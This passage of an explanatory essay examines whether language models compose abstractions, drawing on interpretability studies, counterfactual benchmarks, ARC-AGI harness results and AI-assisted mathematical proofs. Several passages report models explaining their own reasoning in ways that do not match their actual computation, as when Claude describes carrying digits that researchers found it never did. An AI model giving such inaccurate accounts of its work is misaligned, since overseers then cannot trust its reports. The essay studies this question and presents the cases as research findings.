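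The strongest commercial models can do more. Subramani, in an informal test on LessWrong, gave 24 multi-step prompts to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and checked that neither produced any written reasoning. One question asked for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor was the one who gave his name to a certain city's airport, and the prompts identified the city in different ways:

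| How the prompt identified the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The capital furthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The capital furthest downstream on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but with "Albert Einstein's birth city" for Ulm | 20% | 0% |

Each percentage comes from 20 or 50 attempts at a single question, so the difference between 70% and 62% could easily be chance. But Subramani invented many of the questions, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised their answers, and accuracy falls as we would expect if Astra has to work through more steps.

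Subramani describes Astra as a looped transformer and suggests that looping may explain its advantage by giving the model several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers. The results with small looped networks make this plausible, but Astra and Sol presumably differ in many other ways, and nobody outside OpenAI can examine their internals.

### Choosing an operation before calculating

In a word problem, the intermediate result can be an expression rather than a fact. Someone who reads that Ann has 5 apples and buys 3 more has to work out that the problem calls for 5 + 3 before adding. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, found that models do these two things in order, even when they answer immediately. (CoT stands for chain of thought, which means written reasoning.)

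In Llama-3 8B, which has 32 layers, information about the operation reached the end of the prompt around layers 13 and 14. The numbers followed in layers 15 and 16, and the calculation began around layer 18. To test this order, the researchers took the model's activity on a problem that required 5 + 3 and copied it, one layer at a time, into a problem that required 11 − 7:

- At layers 13 and 14, the patch made 18 more likely, because the model now added the second problem's numbers.
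- At layers 15 and 16, the patch increasingly favoured 8, the answer to the first problem, because it also carried that problem's numbers.
- By layer 18, the patch carried everything needed to produce 8.

The rise of 18 is the most informative result because 18 is not the answer to either problem. The patch must have supplied the addition operation, which the model then applied to the numbers it already had.

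The researchers also replaced the first problem's numbers with letters, so that the correct answer was an expression such as *x* − *y*. Copying activity from this problem into one that required 5 + 3 led the model to favour 2, the answer to 5 − 3, even when the two problems told unrelated stories. The activity therefore represents subtraction independently of the numbers and the story, and the later layers combine it with whatever numbers they receive. This is a clear case of composing an abstraction, though the experiments used only simple problems with one or two operations.

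### Adding without a single algorithm

A model may not use one general procedure for arithmetic. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models use a "bag of heuristics", many narrow rules that each help with some calculations. Lindsey and colleagues found something similar when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimates that the sum is near 92. Another group uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to get the sum's last digit, 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. This method works whenever the estimate is off by less than 5.

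The rule for last digits is a table that Claude has memorised, but the table is abstract. It uses the same entry for 36 + 59 and 76 + 19, so it needs only 100 entries, while a table of all pairs of numbers up to 99 would need 10,000. The feature for "6 plus 9" was also active in text that didn't look like arithmetic. In a list of references, it helped Claude work out that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* came out in 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", Claude predicted 1998 instead.

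Claude can also use the result of one sum in another calculation. For (4 + 5) × 3, the features that add 4 and 5 make the answer 9 more likely, but they also activate features that use the 9 as an intermediate step towards 27.

So heuristics can be abstractions, and a model can compose them, but each heuristic works only on a limited range of problems. The addition method taught in school applies the same rule to every column and passes the carry to the next, so it works for numbers of any length. Claude's combination of an estimate and a last digit is enough for two-digit numbers, but longer numbers would require a more precise estimate or more digit rules. A model that has learned many such rules could solve nearly all familiar problems and still fail on longer ones, as GPT-3 did after Dziri and colleagues trained it on multiplication.

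### What does writing the steps add?

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of steps before producing a token. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can read that result back and run through all its layers again. For example, if a model is asked when the director of *Jaws* was born and first writes "Steven Spielberg", it has turned a two-hop question into two single-hop ones. The name also enters at the first layer, so the model can look up the second fact in the layers that normally store it. Looping, where the model runs the same layers repeatedly before producing a token, has a similar effect without writing any text.

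Silent reasoning still matters when a model writes out its steps, however. *Physics of Language Models* points out that if a model can silently combine two facts before each step it writes, the same number of written steps could, in theory, take it through twice as long a chain of facts.

Evidence from mathematics agrees with this. On grade-school word problems, Cheng and colleagues found that written reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 63 percentage points. The gain was almost as large (59 points) when the model received the expression and only had to calculate it. The gain was much smaller when the model had to give the expression without calculating it (18 points for problems with numbers and 7 for problems with letters). On the problems with letters, Llama-3 8B gave the right expression only 46% of the time and Qwen2.5-32B 77%, so the small gain can't be explained by models already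 being nearly perfect at this.

When Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest word directions from Claude, its accuracy on word problems fell much less when it could write out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly. They suggest that the written reasoning holds the intermediate results that Claude would otherwise have to keep in its internal activity.

But the text may not describe how the model reached its answer. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers had found no such procedure when they traced its computation. They point out that a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to do arithmetic in whatever way makes its predictions accurate.

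In that example, Claude had already given its answer, so the explanation could not have affected it. Steps written before an answer can affect it, because the model reads them as it continues. To test whether they do, researchers can change a written step and see whether the answer changes, just as they do with internal activity. Even if the answer changes, the model may have done other steps without writing them down, and models like GPT-6 Astra can now do several of those between one written word and the next.

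## What happens when the surface of a problem changes?

Few people can look inside GPT-6 Astra or Claude, but anyone can change a question and see whether the answer changes as it should. Many tests of abstraction do this by keeping the rule behind a problem and changing its surface, such as the names, numbers, symbols or conventions. A model that uses the rule should do about as well as before, while one that matches surface patterns should do worse. Li and Webb used the same logic when they reversed the usual roles of words in their puzzles for small networks.

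The main problem is that the changed version may be harder. In base 9, where nine is written "10", 37 + 45 is 83. Most adults would do such sums slowly and make mistakes, but this wouldn't show that they had memorised their answers in base 10. Researchers therefore often give the changed problems to people too. If people do as well as before and a model does worse, the model has some difficulty that people lack, but that difficulty may have nothing to do with abstraction.

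*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu and colleagues, 2023), an early test of this kind, changed the conventions of eleven familiar tasks. For instance, it used base 9 for arithmetic and swapped the starting places of the knights and bishops in chess. GPT-4 and the other models tested could still solve some of the changed problems, but they did much worse than on the originals.

### An alphabet in a different order

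One dispute shows how hard such a drop is to interpret. In 2023, Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that GPT-3 matched or beat university students on letter-string analogies, which use examples such as "i j k" changing to "i j l". Webb, Yang and colleagues later gave these problems to Llama3-70B.

Lewis and Mitchell objected that GPT-3 might have relied on the many alphabetical sequences in its training text. In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), they rearranged the alphabet, gave the new order in the prompt, and set the same kinds of problem to people and to three GPT models. Suppose "b" and "u" swap places. If "i j k" changes to "i j l", then "r s t" should change to "r s b", because "b" now follows "t". Someone still using the ordinary alphabet would answer "r s u". People's accuracy stayed high with the altered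 alphabets, but the models' accuracy fell sharply.

Webb and colleagues replied that the altered problems also require counting. To use an unfamiliar order, a model has to work out each letter's position in a list, and language models of that time were bad at this. When the researchers let GPT-4 write and run code to do the counting, it solved altered problems about as well as people did.

Lewis and Mitchell had already checked that the models could usually name the next letter in an altered alphabet. That seems to count against this reply, but small errors add up when a problem requires several such lookups. Suppose a model finds the right rule in 95% of problems, whatever the alphabet, and each problem takes four lookups. If it gets each lookup right 99.5% of the time with the ordinary alphabet and 90% of the time with an altered one, it will solve 93% of the ordinary problems but only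 62% of the altered ones. The model would pass a check on single letters, yet its score would fall by 31 points with no change in how often it finds the rule.

The result with code favours Webb's side, because a program gives the right answer only if whoever writes it has found the right rule. But GPT-4 used a tool to get this result, and Lewis and Mitchell can fairly reply that a person needs no tool to say what follows "t" in a list on the page.

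Yang and colleagues' analysis of Llama3-70B's internals suggests how both sides could be right. On ordinary letter strings, the model fetched a letter and then turned it into the next one in the parts of each layer that process positions separately. Those parts can't read the rest of the prompt, so the order of the alphabet must come from the model's weights. With an altered alphabet, attention heads would have to look up the order in the prompt instead. A model could therefore represent "the next letter" abstractly and still fail, because it has learned to find the next letter only in the ordinary alphabet.

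### New names, numbers and symbols

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, applied the same idea to grade-school word problems. The researchers turned 100 problems into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. Most models did worse on the new versions, though the strongest lost little. Accuracy fell much further, by up to 65%, when the researchers added a remark that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. For example, one problem mentioned that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average, and many models subtracted those five from the total.

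Both results are hard to interpret, because new numbers can make the arithmetic harder, and a pupil who knows that every number in a school problem usually matters might subtract the kiwis too. The researchers did not test people on the changed problems, so we can't tell how many would make the same mistake.

The models in these studies are now old. A newer test comes from Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, which uses Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to make the same change to a new grid. Language models usually receive the grids as rows of digits, with one digit for each of ten colours. The researchers replaced every digit with a punctuation mark or other symbol, so that 0 became "!" and 1 became "?", and tested OpenAI's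 GPT-5.2 twice on each version:

| Puzzles | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2% and 80.8% | 63.2% and 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5% and 23.5% | 16.8% and 13.5% |

The swap changes nothing about the puzzles because the digits were arbitrary, but the model lost about a sixth of its score on the first set and a third on the second. Beger and colleagues suggest that training on ARC puzzles has fitted models like GPT-5.2 to the usual digits.

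That is plausible, but there are two other explanations. The digit 0 usually stands for the black background, and a model can guess without ARC training that 0 means "nothing here", whereas "!" has no such association. A row of punctuation marks may also be harder to read, because the tokenizer can merge neighbouring marks into one token. Asking the model to copy or rotate symbol grids would show how much of the drop comes from trouble reading them. Newer models solve nearly all the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles when the grids use digits, so the swap is worth repeating with them.

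In all of these tests, the model kept much of its ability. GPT-5.2 solved about two thirds of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in a notation it had probably rarely seen, so it can't have relied entirely on the digits, although something about them helped.

### Asking models to state the rule

A drop in accuracy doesn't show what a model was doing before the change. In their main study, Beger and colleagues therefore asked three models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4) to give both the finished grid and the rule they had used. The 480 puzzles came from ConceptARC, an easier relative of ARC that covers 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". The researchers also had rules from people who had solved the same puzzles as pictures.

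In one puzzle, the top and bottom objects disappear and the rest stay. Claude gave this rule. Gemini instead proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties with the digits that represent their colours, and removing the first two. Its rule fits all the examples, but only by accident, and it produced the wrong grid in the test. The researchers called rules like Claude's intended and rules like Gemini's unintended, and put rules that did not fit the examples in a third group.

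The table shows the results when the models could also run Python code. The second column gives the share of a model's correct grids that came with an unintended or wrong rule.

| Model | Correct grids, from text | Of these, without the intended rule | Correct grids, from pictures | Intended rules, from pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
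| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

People gave the correct grid 73% of the time, and only about 7% of their correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule. When o3 received the puzzles as text, it was slightly more accurate than people, but its correct grids more often came with such a rule. With text, accuracy therefore overstated how often the models had grasped the intended concept.

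When the problems were presented as pictures, accuracy understated how often the models found the intended rule. All three found the rule more often than they produced the correct grid, four times as often in Gemini's case. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, and o3 improved a great deal when it could run image-processing code. As in the letter-string dispute, a solver may know the rule but fail at another step.

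The comparison with people is less certain than it looks. The researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct grids, because the rules were missing or unclear. Without counting those, people solved at least 54% of all puzzles with the intended rule, about the same as o3's 55%. If most of the unclassified rules were the intended ones, the human figure would be close to 68%. People also saw colours instead of digits, so they could not have used Gemini's way of breaking ties. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested people on rows of digits. They reply that they are criticising the inference that high scores on digit grids show human-like abstraction, and that this inference fails whatever people would do.

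### Is an unintended rule less abstract?

By the definitions used here, Gemini's rule is an abstraction, because it works on any grid whatever the shapes and colours, and a composition, because it has several steps that each use the result of the one before. Another rule from a model is also a small program over variables. It finds the values that appear least often, sorts them, and returns the second smallest, whereas the intended rule was to return the colour in the middle.

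These rules use poorly chosen variables. They depend on the order of the digits, which nobody meant to carry information, so recolouring the grid would change their answers. Small networks had the same problem when they used watermarks to classify handwritten digits. The study is therefore better evidence about whether models abstract as people do than about whether they abstract at all.

The wording of the rules suggests a similar difference. People's rules more often mentioned objects and shapes, while the models' more often mentioned cells, rows and values. Beger and colleagues treat this as preliminary because they chose the word lists by hand. A model that receives a grid as rows of digits would also naturally describe it in those terms.

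The rule a model states may not be the one it used, as Claude's account of its own addition showed. Beger and colleagues compared each stated rule with the grid that came with it and found that the two matched in over 90% of the cases they examined. Matches on wrong answers are the best evidence that the model used its stated rule, because few other rules would produce the same error, such as removing exactly the objects that Gemini removed. Matches on correct grids are weaker evidence because many rules would fit a correct grid, including one the model made up afterwards.

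The models' rules also varied between attempts at the same puzzle. When the researchers ran 48 puzzles three times, a model's rule fell into the same group each time in only about 55% of cases. A model may therefore not have a single rule for a puzzle, because it can find the intended rule on one attempt and a shortcut on the next.

### The ARC-AGI record

ARC-AGI is a test with a changing surface, because every puzzle has a new rule. GPT-3 solved none of the first set in 2020, and GPT-4o solved 5% in 2024, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* by ARC Prize, the nonprofit foundation that runs the benchmark. In December 2024, an early version of o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. People averaged 64% on a somewhat easier public set.

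The foundation has since released two harder versions. ARC-AGI-2 has more complex grid puzzles. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games that come without instructions, so a player has to find out by acting what the objects do and what the goal is. A selection from ARC Prize's *Results* shows how quickly models improved on it:

| Date (2026) | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
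|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

For the first two versions, ARC Prize gives models no tools. They receive the puzzle and return a grid.

The foundation also runs a competition in which entries must work offline on limited hardware. The best entry in 2025 solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in the results released on 4 December 2026, Yi-Chia Chen's entry solved 91.25% and four teams passed the 85% target. The winning entry on ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56%, and the grand prize for that benchmark remains unclaimed.

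Some of these systems do some of the composing outside the network. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Several copies of an open model write, run, and revise programs that turn one grid into another. For the games, each copy tries a few moves, then records the rules it has confirmed or ruled out in files it can read later. The finished program is an explicit composition of operations that anyone can inspect, but how the model produced it remains unclear.

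### Why GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9%

The ARC-AGI-3 scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that shows a model the game, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep. The provider's harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next. When the history grows too long, it replaces the older part with a summary (compaction).

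OpenAI had identified the problem in July with its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans or conclusions behind those moves. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the earliest moves disappeared too. If the model worked out on the third move that touching a blue tile opens a door, it would have to work that out again on the fourth unless it had written it down. Retaining the reasoning and using compaction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

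For GPT-6 Astra, the harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

The headline figures of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different levels of effort as well as different harnesses. At high effort on both harnesses, the gap is even larger, at 45 points. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's 99.9% also shouldn't be compared with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored in July, because Sol used the standard harness. On that harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still an eightfold increase in under two months.

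The Next Web also notes that Astra scored 96.7% in the provider's harness with reasoning effort set to "none". That setting presumably leaves little hidden reasoning to preserve, so most of the benefit must come from something else, perhaps keeping a better record of the game. Astra may also do several steps silently before each move, as it did in Subramani's questions about cities and chemical elements.

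The score measures efficiency by comparing the number of actions a model takes on each level with a human baseline, so a model that finishes every game but wastes many moves will not get 100%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

Later models show the same gap. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the provider's harness and 70.3% with the standard one, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%. The choice of harness therefore affects which model ranks first, as well as the models' scores.

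### Which harness is the fairer test?

The provider's harness seems the better test of whether a model can discover the rules of an unfamiliar game and use them. People who play the games remember what they were thinking a moment ago, and a player who forgets a rule has still discovered it. But the standard harness lets a model keep notes, so memory doesn't fully explain the lower scores there. A player who knows which discoveries matter can record them in a few lines and lose little, but Astra's notes evidently left out something it needed.

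A test can also overstate a model's ability to abstract, because the harness can contain the abstraction that the test is meant to measure. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game with a harness handmade for games like it, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The people who wrote the harness had done the abstracting, and their work did not carry over to the unfamiliar game.

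In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rejects harnesses built for ARC-AGI-3 but accepts general settings that every customer can use. Retained reasoning and compaction are acceptable by this standard because neither contains knowledge of the benchmark, such as its tiles, doors or grids.

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, presents a harder case. Their harness makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. The harness contains no rules of any particular game, but it includes instructions for investigating one. With two Claude models, it scored 99% on the public games, although the researchers reran low-scoring games on a stronger model and kept the better result. Presumably the models could already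 find these rules, but without the harness they did not organise their work well enough to do so.

### What does a high score rule out?

ARC Prize tests models on puzzles that it has not published, so a model can't have memorised the answers. But ARC Prize has to send the puzzles to the companies whose models it tests, and although those companies agree not to keep them, it acknowledges that some could leak over time. It therefore compares scores on public and unpublished puzzles, and treats a narrowing gap as a warning.

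A score near 100% also shows that these models do more than repeat what usually follows a given text. The examples in each puzzle determine the answer, and a model has to generalize from them.

A high score on ARC-AGI doesn't rule out a large stock of templates. Companies can train models on the published puzzles and on any number of artificial ones, and a new puzzle may need only a familiar template with new values. Chollet, who created the benchmark, counts this as a lesser kind of reasoning. Faisal mentions a model with 76 million parameters, fewer than the smallest GPT-2, that was trained from scratch and scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. The winner of the 2025 competition scored lower, though on a different set of puzzles. A 76-million-parameter network can't store much knowledge about the world, so specialised training must be enough for a good share of these puzzles.

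Templates are a weaker explanation for Astra's results on the games. Players aren't told a game's rules or goal, and they need a long series of correct inferences to finish it in few moves. ARC Prize reports that Astra described how each game works in logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of objects and plan moves. This looks very much like composing abstractions in text that people can read. To test whether Astra's moves depend on that text, someone could change one rule in its notes, for instance so that blue tiles close doors, and see whether its next moves follow the false rule. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and it says that the benchmark has a tight scope, since the games have fixed goals and always respond in the same way to the same move.

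### Problems that nobody had solved

Open problems in mathematics largely avoid the worry about familiar templates. In May 2026, a general-purpose OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks of points and lines. The mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859.

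No model could have found these proofs in its training text, because they did not yet exist. Resemblance to a single known proof can't explain them either, because mathematicians had already tried everything that obviously resembled a solution. Whatever produced the proofs must have combined many steps in an order nobody had used before. This is stronger evidence of composition by the whole system than any benchmark score.

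It leaves open what the steps are and how the model finds them. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* presents computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati's view that models do "approximate retrieval", which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. On this view, a model has absorbed a huge number of written arguments. The text it generates helps it retrieve similar fragments, which it combines into something that may be correct. Training on mathematics and code makes this work better, because a checker can identify which attempts succeeded.

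A model that guesses poorly can still find a long proof if a program checks each step. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps and the model has a one-in-ten chance of guessing each one. It would write the whole proof correctly about once in 10²⁰ attempts. If a proof checker such as Lean confirms each step before the model goes on, about 200 guesses are enough on average. The model's success would then be due mostly to the search, and it could base each guess on resemblance to known proofs.

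This argument has a gap, however. A checker can confirm that a step is valid, but countless valid steps lead nowhere. To get through 20 steps in 200 guesses, the model also has to recognise which steps bring it closer to the goal. If experts have failed to solve the problem for decades, there are no earlier solutions to learn this from. The model needs some sense of what makes an argument promising that carries over from other problems, which would be an abstraction, though perhaps a vague one.

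Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the model solved the unit distance problem through its own reasoning, without the proof checker Lean. He thinks the model's written reasoning, which he describes as similar to a person's, settles the matter. But OpenAI published only a rewritten summary of that text. Even the full text would not settle how the model works, because written reasoning can be a poor guide to what a model does. Kambhampati's laboratory found that a model did no worse on a formal reasoning task when the researchers replaced its correct written steps with wrong or irrelevant ones. Another study found that 30 to 60% of the written steps in several open models had hardly any effect on their answers to mathematics questions.

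Results like these fit the view that models reason just as well as they fit approximate retrieval, which Kambhampati takes them to support. A third study found that a model could use a string of dots in place of written steps. The dots contain no argument that could aid retrieval, but they give a transformer more positions at which to compute. Any useful work must therefore happen in the model's internal activity, which is where Gurnee and colleagues saw Claude work through 21 and 42 on the way to 49. Unreliable text is therefore not evidence that a model doesn't reason.

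It would help to look for the intermediate results of a proof inside the model while it writes one, and to swap them as researchers have swapped "Texas" for "California". If a model relied on a lemma it had just proved, replacing its internal representation of that lemma with another should predictably change what it tries next. Only the companies that own these models can do this, and so far they have published intermediate results for questions about spiders and capitals and for short sums, but not for proofs.
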